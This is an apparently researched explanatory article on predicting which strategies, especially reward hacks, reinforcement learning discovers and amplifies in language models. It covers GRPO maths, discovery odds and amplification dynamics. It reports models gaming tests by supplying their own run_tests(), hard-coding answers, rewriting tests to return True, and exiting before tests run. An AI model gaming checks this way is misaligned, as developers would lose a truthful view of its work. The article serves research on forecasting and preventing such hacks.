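# Predicting which strategies long-horizon reinforcement learning will discover

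## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what there is to predict

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a rule scores the attempt, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, first train them to continue text and then use reinforcement learning to improve them at tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. The training strengthens whatever earned the score, which can include shortcuts the developers did not intend. Long-horizon reinforcement learning applies the same procedure to attempts that take many steps, such as repairing a program by reading its files, editing them and running tests.

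The model being trained is called the *policy*. In each situation, it defines a probability distribution over what it does next. One complete attempt sampled from the policy is a *rollout*, or an *episode* when the task has many steps. Sampling is random, so the same prompt produces different attempts, and training uses the differences between them.

### One coding task, one training step

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained two small language models on a set of 992 programming problems. In one problem, the model has to write a short Python method that takes any three integers in a permitted range and returns the largest number that can be made by joining their binary forms in some order. For 1, 2 and 3 the answer is 30, because 11, 1 and 10 join to make 11110, which is binary for 30.

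The training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. At each training step Deng and colleagues drew 16 prompts and sampled 16 rollouts for each. A program then scored every rollout: 0.5 points if the code compiles, and 3 more if it passes either the true tests or a weaker check that a deliberate loophole in the set-up exposes. GRPO converts the scores r_1 to r_G of the G rollouts on one prompt into *advantages*:

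A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

The advantage measures how far a rollout's reward is above or below its group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation. Suppose the 16 rollouts on the binary puzzle have a mean reward of 1.375 and a standard deviation of 1.44.

| Rollout | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 4 | 3.5 | +1.47 |
| Wrong code that passes the weaker check | 1 | 3.5 | +1.47 |
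| Code that compiles and fails both checks | 9 | 0.5 | −0.61 |
| Code that does not compile | 2 | 0 | −0.95 |

GRPO then updates the parameters. For each rollout, it divides the rollout's probability under the new parameters by its probability under the old ones, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It changes the parameters to increase the average of these products, which makes rollouts with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable. To limit the change, GRPO uses clipping, which removes the gain from pushing the ratio beyond a set distance from 1, and a penalty that discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The next step samples new rollouts from the updated policy.

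Under this formula, if all 16 rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In the version of GRPO that scores only finished outputs, as *DeepSeekMath* describes it, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so when a page of sound reasoning ends in a cheat that passes, the update reinforces both the reasoning and the cheat. Rare successes also get large advantages. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) showed that when the reward is either 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, a success has advantage √((1−p)/p) and a failure has −√(p/(1−p)). One success in a group of 16 therefore gets +3.87, while each failure gets −0.26.

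### Proxy reward and reward hack

The designers of the binary puzzle want a program that solves it, but training optimises the score out of 3.5. A score that stands in for the real goal is called a *proxy reward*. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as r*(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y, and the proxy as r̃(x, y). They call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Training needs a proxy because nobody can measure r* directly.

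In the binary puzzle, the model reads that its solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", but the prompt never shows that function. A rollout can define its own `run_tests()`, and the loophole check will run it. If the rollout writes a method that always returns 0 and then a `run_tests()` that checks nothing, it earns 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution. This is a *reward hack*, meaning behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing the intended task. The specific way of carrying it out, here supplying one's own tests, is an *exploit*.

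Scoring by tests partly reduces this problem. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) scored competition code by running it against predefined test cases. The company avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with such judges in large-scale training. But a test suite is still a proxy, since code can pass the tests and fail on inputs they don't cover.

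Hackability also has a formal definition, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) takes from Skalse and colleagues (2022). A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies such that moving from one to the other raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, so a forecaster still has to predict whether a particular training run will move from the better policy to the worse one.

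### Two definitions of a strategy

The natural unit to forecast is a *strategy*, a group of rollouts that solve a task in the same way and that training strengthens or weakens together. Individual rollouts are too fine a unit, since a long one almost never recurs word for word. Researchers have defined strategies precisely in two quite different ways.

One approach is to choose categories in advance and label each rollout. Deng and colleagues use three: correct, hacking and other. The labels are clear to a human reader, but drawing the boundaries takes judgement. In the puzzles with the `run_tests()` loophole, a rollout that solves the problem but also supplies rigged tests counts as hacking, because the rigged tests show an attempt to cheat. A second set of puzzles shows the example tests in the prompt and rewards any code that passes them. In these puzzles, code counts as hacking only if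 it passes every visible example and fails every hidden test, which is a sign that the answers are hard-coded. A partly correct algorithm that passes the examples is labelled "other", although it earns full reward. Because "other" includes both failures and fully rewarded behaviour, a forecaster who tracks only the share of rollouts labelled hacking will miss some of the behaviour that the reward strengthens.

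Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, start from the update instead. For each rollout i they take U_i, the gradient of the log-probability of that rollout with respect to the model's parameters. It is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the rollout more likely. An update on another rollout j moves the parameters by η·A_j·U_j, where η is the learning rate and A_j the advantage. To first order, the log-probability of rollout i then changes by η·A_j·K_ij, where

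K_ij = U_i·U_j

is the *coupling kernel*. If K_ij is positive, rewarding j also strengthens i. A negative value means that rewarding j weakens i, and a value near zero means that the two hardly affect each other.

Rollouts i and j count as neighbours if K_ij is positive and, for every examined rollout k, K_ik and K_jk differ by at most a fraction ε of the largest coupling in the set. Two rollouts belong to the same strategy if they have exactly the same neighbours. Without this last condition the groups could overlap, because a rollout can be a neighbour of two others that differ too much to be neighbours of each other.

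A toy model with two parameters shows how rollouts can be grouped into strategies by their couplings alone, without reference to their content. Let U_1 = (2, 1), U_2 = (2, 0.9) and U_3 = (−1, 2). Then K_12 = 4.9, K_13 = 0 and K_23 = −0.2, and the largest coupling is K_11 = 5. With ε = 0.05, the allowance is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The coupling profiles of rollouts 1 and 2 differ by at most 0.2, so they form one strategy, and rollout 3 forms another.

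Huang and colleagues tested whether groups defined this way match ones a person would recognise. They collected correct solutions to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then had a different language model sort the solutions by method, and compared the couplings at ε = 0.05. Couplings were much stronger between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, where they were weak or negative. This gives limited support for using human labels as a stand-in for the kernel, which is impractical to track throughout training. The test covered only correct mathematics solutions from one model, and no reward hacks. The definition also applies to one prompt at a time, whereas a trick like rigging `run_tests()` may spread across hundreds of prompts. And the couplings shift as the parameters change,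 so Huang and colleagues fix the grouping at the start of training in their proof that, under certain conditions, GRPO concentrates nearly all the probability on a single strategy.

### Four forecasts, from easier to harder

The easiest forecast is whether a known exploit will spread during a run of a given length. Someone has already named the exploit and written a detector for it, so the forecaster only has to answer yes or no. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that sells training infrastructure, suggests that "yes" is often the safe answer. The company asked a one-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one arbitrary word, a different word in each run. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories at the start and 47.7% after 100 training steps, and its share was still rising. The experiment used small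 models and a toy exploit. In another version, with a three-billion-parameter model, the exploit did not take off within 100 steps under one wording of the prompt, so the answer depends on the length of the run.

Predicting when the exploit will spread is harder. In the forest stories, "copper" started at 0.31% and reached half of all stories in 45 steps. "Tuesday" started at about half that frequency and had not reached half of all stories after more than 90 steps. (Two occurrences and one occurrence in 640 stories would give these starting rates, and with counts that small the true frequencies are uncertain.) Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacks more often before training can take longer to reach *onset*, the point where half its rollouts are hacks. The order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt all shift the onset. It also varies by chance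 between runs with identical settings, so Deng and colleagues predict a distribution of onset steps rather than a single step.

When several exploits earn the same reward, the reward alone doesn't determine which one will come to dominate training. It may not be the one that is most frequent at the start. In the puzzles with visible examples, rollouts that passed only those examples were mostly ordinary wrong implementations, and plain hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. Forecasting this would require knowing how strongly success with a behaviour on one prompt strengthens the same behaviour on others, which initial frequencies don't measure.

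The hardest strategy to predict is one that nobody has listed. It has no detector and no measured starting frequency. Neither definition of a strategy helps much, since a labeller can only file the behaviour under "other" and the coupling kernel groups only rollouts that someone has already sampled. Moya and colleagues cite an example from Helff and colleagues (2026), in which the task was to infer a general rule from labelled examples, and the checker verified only that the answer labelled the examples correctly. Trained models often skipped the rule and listed the label of each example. This exploit looks obvious once described, but a forecaster would have had to think of it before seeing it.

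The order is approximate. Predicting which exploit will win is easy when one is a thousand times more common than its rivals, and a "whether" forecast can be difficult when the run is short.

### Why the average reward does not answer these questions

The average pass rate on held-out problems seems fairly predictable in these training runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits it with an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. The fits generally leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time, after which the curve is regular. A rare strategy could begin to develop during that omitted period.

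Average scores change smoothly partly because averaging evens out variation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the mean over five benchmarks follows a smoother path than some of the individual benchmarks, and warns that a good fit to the mean does not make each benchmark predictable. Similarly, we should not assume that a good fit to the score on one benchmark lets us predict which strategies earn the reward.

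Moya and colleagues show how reward can rise while correctness falls. Let p_G be the probability that the policy produces a correct answer and p_H the probability that it produces a hack, and suppose that the checker accepts both. The expected reward is p = p_G + p_H, regardless of the split. If p_G falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while p_H rises from 0.01 to 0.60, the expected reward rises from 0.31 to 0.80, so the training curve looks excellent even though the model has become worse at the task. Correctness falls whenever the loss from accepted answers turning into hacks outweighs the gain from more answers being accepted. If q is the share of hacks among accepted answers, this happens when p times the rate of change of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of change of p.

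They also prove that the full record of training, with every prompt, response and score, has the same statistical distribution whether or not some of the accepted answers are hacks, so a monitor that sees only that record cannot tell whether there are any. The proof assumes that the checker is the only source of information about correctness, so it does not apply to someone who reads the rollouts and knows the subject.

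This problem is worst early in training, when a forecast would be most useful. Under the binary puzzle's scoring rule, an exploit that appears in one rollout in a thousand adds at most 0.003 points to an average that can range up to 3.5, which is far too little to notice. Forecasting strategies is therefore more like forecasting rare events, such as floods or equipment failures, than extending a trend line. It depends on the small probability that a strategy appears in any one rollout and on the number of rollouts. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of its model that learned by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. A behaviour with a constant one-in-a-million chance per rollout would appear about five times in that many rollouts.

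## How a rare successful behaviour is first found

Reinforcement learning can directly reward only what the policy has already produced, so a reward hack cannot spread until a rollout contains it and earns the reward. How soon that happens depends on the hack's *initial probability*, p, the chance that a single rollout contains it before reinforcement learning starts. In tasks with many steps, p depends on the chances at every step and can be very small.

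### The wait for the first success

Suppose that rollouts are independent, that p stays constant and that every appearance of the behaviour earns the reward. One rollout misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and N rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

where the approximation holds for small p. Only the product pN matters, so a behaviour that is ten times rarer needs a run ten times as long.

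Let m be the mean number of rollouts up to and including the first success. The first rollout counts as one. With probability 1 − p it fails, and an average of m more rollouts are needed, so m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. The table shows both results for a run that samples 256 rollouts per step.

| Initial probability p | Chance of a success within 1,000 steps | Mean wait | A tenth of runs have succeeded by | Nine tenths have succeeded by |
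|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 23% | 3,900 steps | step 410 | step 9,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 92% | 390 steps | step 42 | step 900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.99% | 39 steps | step 5 | step 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | practically certain | 4 steps | step 1 | step 9 |

The standard deviation of the wait is √(1 − p)/p, which for small p is almost the same as the mean, so even a forecaster who knows p exactly can't say much about when the first success will come. Two runs can have the same starting model, prompts and settings but different *seeds*, the random numbers that fix the sampling. If p is 1 in 1,000, both will almost certainly find the behaviour within the first twenty or thirty steps, and nobody will notice the difference. If p is 1 in 100,000, one run may find it at step 40 and the other at step 900. If p is 1 in a million, only about one run in four will find it within 1,000 steps.

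GRPO samples rollouts in groups on the same prompt, which breaks the assumption of independence. An average success rate over all prompts can therefore make discovery look faster than it will be. Suppose a hack works on one prompt in 1,000, and the policy uses it half the time on that prompt. Averaged over all prompts, p is 1 in 2,000, and the formula gives a 12% chance of at least one success in a step of 256 rollouts. But if the step consists of 16 rollouts on each of 16 prompts, it has only a 1.6% chance of including the right prompt, so the mean wait is about 60 steps instead of 8.

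### Why a first success may not take hold

GRPO learns only from mixed groups, those in which some rollouts score higher than others. With a reward of 0 or 1, a group of G rollouts is mixed with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is now the chance of success on that prompt by any route. If p is 1% and G is 16, this comes to 15%. The other 85% of groups are almost all complete failures. Unanimous groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

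Bay and Yearick also derived the update from a mixed group. If k of the G rollouts succeed, the update is the difference between the average gradients of the successes and the failures, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. One success in 16 gives a multiplier of 0.24, compared with a maximum of 0.5 for an even split, so GRPO responds quite strongly to a lone success.

Training doesn't reinforce a hack when the other 15 rollouts in its group solved the task properly, because all 16 then have the same reward. A hack has the most effect on prompts that the policy usually fails. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, saw this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a second language model as the judge. Some of the judges accepted empty answers, such as a lone "{", as correct. They compared 12 pairs of runs, each with one run on hard problems, which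 the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and one on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. Empty answers took over in seven of the runs on hard problems and none of the runs on easy ones. Where the judge was vulnerable, an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The two sets also drew on different problem collections in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

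Even a success with a large advantage may have no lasting effect. An update shifts the log-probability of a behaviour, so it multiplies the behaviour's probability p by some factor. Suppose one success doubles p from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. The mean wait for the next success falls from 390 steps to 195, but during those steps the updates from tens of thousands of other rollouts change the same parameters.

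Lyu and colleagues found that a behaviour can appear in training well before it takes over, or without taking over at all. Before reinforcement learning, their model gave empty or manipulative answers of 14 known types 19 times in 174,760 responses, or about once in 9,200. At that rate, a run of 76,800 rollouts is almost certain to contain at least one. In a run of that length, with a judge known to be vulnerable, the model produced five such answers, though the judge may not have accepted them all, and none of the 14 types took hold. In other runs, Lyu and colleagues first made these answers more frequent by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. The types that took over in those runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before their onset, defined as a sustained rise of five percentage points.

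If onset takes hundreds of successes, its timing should vary proportionally less than that of the first success. If each attempt succeeds with constant probability p, the wait for the k-th success has mean k/p and standard deviation of about √k/p, so the relative spread is about 1/√k. This is about 100% for the first success and 6% for the 250th. Reinforcement raises p along the way, so the chance timing of the early successes matters more than this calculation allows. Still, onset should probably be fairly regular for a behaviour that appears several times per step from the start, and erratic for one that appears once in hundreds of steps.

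While a rare behaviour waits, training on other successes can make it rarer. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group is mixed, and so changes the policy, without containing a particular rare kind of success. Let μ be the chance that a rollout succeeds in any way, and τ the chance that it succeeds in the rare way. The probability is

(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

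The first term is the chance that no rollout shows the rare success. The other two subtract the chances that all rollouts succeed in other ways and that all fail. With μ = 50% and τ = 1%, the result is 49% for groups of 2, 85% for groups of 16 and 8% for groups of 256. In very small groups, the rollouts often all succeed or all fail, which produces no update. Very large groups usually include the rare success. Developers commonly use sizes in between, where most updates strengthen only the common solutions. Plyusov and colleagues simulated training with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct answers.

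*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) goes further and calls the loss irreversible once a solution's probability is far below 1/G, because the solution then gets effectively no gradient. This seems right for a solution to one prompt that the run visits only a few times, but it is too strong for a hack that works on every prompt. With G = 16, a probability of 1 in 10,000 is far below 1/G, yet 256,000 rollouts would contain about 26 examples. Both analyses also treat each solution as a separate option that loses probability when others gain. In a language model, solutions share parameters, so an update on one can raise the probability of another if the coupling between them is positive. An unsampled hack may therefore become either more or less likely.

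### What sets the initial probability

For a hack to succeed, the model has to attempt it and the attempt has to work. The text the model has trained on affects both. In preliminary work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a Claude model on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The documents discussed hacking in general terms and contained no examples. After briefly training the model further on answer format, the researchers gave it programming tasks in which its code could overwrite the function that tested the code. The model attempted this in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. Without training on the documents, the model attempted it in 0.02% of cases and never succeeded.

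These rates are small, but at a rate of 0.03%, training with 256 rollouts per step would produce a first success after about 13 steps on average. Later training can undo the effect. When Hu and colleagues trained the model on the documents and then gave it more realistic training as an assistant, the overwriting rate fell to zero or within measurement error of zero.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a model on invented documents that described specific ways of cheating on programming tests. They then applied reinforcement learning in Anthropic's own coding environments, where those hacks worked. One hack ends the program with a success code before any test runs. In a second version, the prompt described the hacks instead. The models learned to hack, and then misbehaved in unrelated situations,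 which is the paper's main subject. Because the researchers supplied the exploits, the experiment shows that a model can learn a known hack through reinforcement learning once documents or prompts have described it, but not how often a model would discover such a hack without that help.

The models and environments in that study were private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published a replication with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models on about 70,000 documents describing three hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three hacks 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. The trained models' behaviour changed far less. On coding problems with no hint in the prompt, they hacked extremely rarely,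 and the original models never did.

During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, then learned to hack in each of two runs, but neither of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did. When the prompt also described the hacks, all four models learned them. The results may have differed because OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models as assistants, whereas the Olmo models had only a short course of instruction training. That would fit the earlier finding that realistic assistant training suppresses test overwriting, but Golechha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

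The run's settings also mattered. Golechha and colleagues had to use larger groups to get document-trained models to hack, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare success. They also raised the upper clipping limit, which lets a sampled rollout gain probability faster. Hacking became more consistent when they switched to harder problems, as we would expect if hacks have the most effect in groups where the other rollouts fail.

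*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a second replication, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The prompt described the hacks, and each run lasted only 24 steps. In some runs, the model never learned to hack. When it was first trained on documents that presented hacking as acceptable, it was hacking within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run. The documents also explained the hacks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about the hacks from the effect of being told they are acceptable.

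Examples of hacking can also enter the training data by accident. Before starting reinforcement learning, developers often train a small model on the written solutions of a stronger one, a process called distillation. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Countdown-Code*, using a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and can edit both. The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This filter could not remove solutions that had passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the test so that it always returned "True". These made up about 1.2% of the solutions kept, fewer than 200.

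Without distillation, two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After distillation, hacking was close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but several more models began hacking within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, reached a hacking rate of 96% in the final evaluation. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated reinforcement learning on this model, hacking stayed near zero. This comparison is the best evidence that the cheating examples caused the hacking, though it covers only one model.

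A cheating rate "close to zero" could still include some hacks. If the distilled model cheated at the rate in its training data, 1.2%, a graph from 0 to 100% would barely show it, but 256 rollouts would contain about three hacks. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest that such a rate is plausible. They planted empty answers in the fine-tuning data and measured how often the model produced them. Answers that made up 2.0% of the examples appeared in 1.9–2.6% of responses, and those that made up 1.0% appeared in 0.4–0.7%.

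Contamination did not always lead to much hacking. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked after training on the same distilled solutions, and the hacking rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues also tested three small models with 2,000 examples each, varying the share that were hacks. Hacking began later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were. The examples may also determine which hack a model finds. The distilled seven-billion-parameter model cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, as the examples described above did. A three-billion-parameter model that hacked without distillation always changed the target number instead. The two models differ in size as well as training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

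### Tiny probabilities and zero

A language model assigns a positive probability to every possible next token, so no finite text has a probability of exactly zero unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. But a behaviour's probability per rollout, p, can be effectively zero for a run of N rollouts if pN is far below 1. If p is 1 in 10 million, the chance of at least one success is 2.5% in 256,000 rollouts and 41% in the 5.3 million that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. If p is 1 in a trillion, a success is very unlikely in either run.

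If p is tiny, a forecaster should watch the length of the run and the number of rollouts per step, because increasing either may be enough to find the behaviour. If p is effectively zero, extra sampling makes little difference. The behaviour will then appear only if something raises p first, so the forecaster should watch for changes such as new documents, a changed prompt or skills the model picks up during training.

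Sampling the model beforehand often can't tell the two cases apart. If a behaviour has probability p, n samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper confidence limit on p when none of the samples shows the behaviour. For 4,000 samples, the number Lyu and colleagues used, the limit is about 1 in 1,300. A behaviour with that probability would appear about 190 times in 256,000 rollouts, but 4,000 samples without a success are also consistent with a behaviour that will never appear. To show with 95% confidence that a run of 256,000 rollouts has at most a 5% chance of a first success, a forecaster would need about 15 million samples without one, nearly 60 times as many as the run itself.

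A Bayesian estimate can replace an observed success rate of zero, but it can't show how rare an unseen behaviour is. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) uses such an estimate to choose training prompts. After f failures and no successes, the estimate is 1/(2(f + 1)), so it is lower for a prompt that has failed twenty times than for one that has failed once. After 4,000 failures it is 1 in 8,002, which implies a first success after about 31 steps. But it is the same whether the true probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a trillion, because with no successes it depends only on the number of failures and the starting assumption.

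The same limit applies to the original models that "never" hacked in the UK replication, and to a training run that ends without a hack. Hu and colleagues describe a case where low measured rates hid a difference between models. After further training to be helpful, their models reasoned very little about how to obtain reward, whether or not they had previously trained on the documents about hacking. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. All the models hacked more, but those that had trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others.

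## How training amplifies one strategy over others

Once a few rollouts have earned reward with a new strategy, a forecaster needs to know how fast its share of rollouts will grow and which strategies will lose share to it. Simple models of training give formulas for both. Their predictions differ most for rare strategies, because only some of the models assume that training must sample a strategy before strengthening it.

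### The replicator equation

Suppose the policy uses strategy i with probability p_i, and rollouts that use it earn an average reward of r_i. In a short time dt, training multiplies each p_i by e^(r_i·dt), then divides by the total so that the probabilities still add up to 1. For small dt, the multiplied value is about p_i(1 + r_i·dt) and the total is about 1 + r̄·dt, where r̄ is the mean reward of the whole policy. The new probability is therefore about p_i(1 + (r_i − r̄)dt), which gives

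dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄)

This is the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A strategy's share grows when its reward is above the current average and shrinks when its reward is below it.

With only two strategies, let p be the probability of the better one and Δr its advantage in average reward. Then r_1 − r̄ = (1 − p)Δr, and the equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δr. Its solution is an S-shaped curve on which the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of e^(Δr·t). A strategy that starts at p_0 reaches half of all rollouts at

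t = ln((1 − p_0)/p_0)/Δr

For p_0 = 1 in 10,000 and Δr = 1, this is 9.2 units of time. Starting ten times rarer adds only 2.3 units.

The reward gap, Δr, matters more. Suppose a hack always passes and starts at 1 in 10,000 attempts. If honest attempts pass 30% of the time, Δr is 0.7 and the hack reaches half of all attempts after 13 units. If they pass 95% of the time, Δr is 0.05 and the hack takes 184 units to reach half. This fits the runs by Lyu and colleagues, in which empty answers took over on hard problems but never on easy ones.

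Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, apply the same reasoning to unreliable checkers. They define J as the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. In their model, correct answers eventually win whenever J is positive, and the checker's errors only slow them down. If J is negative, incorrect answers take over. When the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards, the outcome switched at J = 0. The corruption affected incorrect answers in general, but a hack is one particular kind of incorrect answer that passes nearly every time. A checker can therefore have a high J overall and still reward that hack more often than honest attempts.

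### Why gradient ascent is slower for rare strategies

The replicator equation changes the log-probability of a rare strategy as readily as that of a common one, but ordinary gradient ascent does not. Suppose each strategy has a score z_i and a probability p_i = e^(z_i)/Σ_j e^(z_j), the *softmax* function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities. The gradient of the mean reward with respect to z_i is then p_i(r_i − r̄). The extra factor p_i appears because only rollouts that use a strategy provide information about it.

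With two strategies, the scores move in opposite directions at the same speed, so their difference grows at the rate 2p(1 − p)Δr and

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δr

The time to half is then

t = [1/p_0 − 1/(1 − p_0) + 2·ln((1 − p_0)/p_0)]/(2Δr) ≈ 1/(2·p_0·Δr)

For p_0 = 1 in 10,000 and Δr = 1, the softmax time is about 5,000. Neither this figure nor the replicator's 9.2 is a number of training steps, and their ratio means little because they are in different units. But we can compare how they depend on p_0. Making the strategy ten times rarer adds 2.3 to the replicator time and multiplies the softmax time by ten.

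The curves also have different shapes. If a strategy starts at 1 in 10,000, the climb from 5% to 50% takes about a third of the total time to reach 50% in the replicator model. Under plain softmax ascent it takes 0.25% of the total, so someone who first notices the strategy at 5% has almost no time left before it reaches 50%.

A language model has no separate score for each strategy, since all strategies share its parameters. To test whether a model can still behave like a mixture of strategies, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions either "as Alice" or "as Bob", with roughly equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. Apart from the labels,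 the questions were identical. They then applied reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name used.

Alice's share rose from about half to nearly 100% in five runs with different seeds. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The model still had the knowledge to answer the B questions, but training had selected a strategy of refusing them. The experiment shows that training can select between existing strategies in a real language model. The strategies were unusually distinct and equally common at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how a rare one grows.

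### What GRPO's normalisation does to a lone success

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a lone success in a group of 16 an advantage of about 3.9. Without the division, the advantage would be 0.94. Bay and Yearick compare GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. All else being equal, a group with one success in 16 produces an update 23% as large as an evenly split group does under Dr. GRPO, and 48% as large under GRPO.

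When only two reward values occur, the division also removes the effect of the size of the gap between them. If everything else earns the same reward, a hack that earns 0.01 more gets the same advantage as one that earns 1 more.

For very large groups, dividing by √(p(1 − p)) turns the softmax equation into dp/dt = 2[p(1 − p)]^(3/2). Rad and colleagues derive this law with a single adjustable score, which halves the speed. With the two scores used here, a strategy takes a time of about 1/√p_0 to reach p = 1/2, or 100 if it starts at 1 in 10,000. This time lies between those given by the logarithmic and 1/p_0 laws.

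Real groups are too small to give a very rare strategy this full benefit. If p is far below 1/G, a group of G rollouts contains a success with probability of about Gp, and the resulting update has size √(G − 1)/G by Bay and Yearick's formula. The expected update is the product of these two, p√(G − 1). It is proportional to p, as in plain softmax ascent, but larger by a factor of √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 for groups of 16. The update follows the square-root law only when the strategy is common enough to appear in most groups.

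The table gives the time to half for a strategy that always earns 1 against a rival that always earns 0. The last three columns use the same unit.

| Initial probability | Replicator | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 | Plain softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 16 | 54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 | 1,300 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14 | 1,000 | 129,000 | 500,000 |

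These rates are averages, and the rarest strategies can vary widely around them because their growth depends on when the first few successes happen to occur. The optimiser can also change the rates. Adam, a common choice, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which can enlarge small but steady signals.

### Where amplification stops

GRPO penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. With penalty strength β, the best policy gives each strategy a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r_i/β). The odds between two strategies therefore grow by a factor of e^(Δr/β), the same as in the replicator model after a time of 1/β. A strategy that starts at 1 in 10,000 rollouts reaches at least half of them only if β is at most Δr/9.2.

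Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any level of dominance short of 100%, the best policy reaches that level once the ratio of reward gap to β passes some finite threshold. The same holds when the penalty uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. A fixed penalty can therefore stop a strategy from taking over if its reward advantage is small, but not if it is large.

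Under GRPO, the effective reward gap depends on the current success rate, so the end point is harder to find. Mroueh treats training as a series of rounds, each of which finds the best policy for the penalised objective, using advantages from the round before. If p_ref is the reference model's success probability on a prompt, the success probability after round n is

p_n = 1/(1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref)·exp(−1/(β√(p_(n−1)(1 − p_(n−1)) + ε))))

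where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the sequence settles, it settles at a *fixed point* p*, a value that the formula maps to itself. The exponential factor always favours success, so p* is always greater than p_ref. Convergence is guaranteed only from a start near p* and only if β exceeds a bound that depends on p*.

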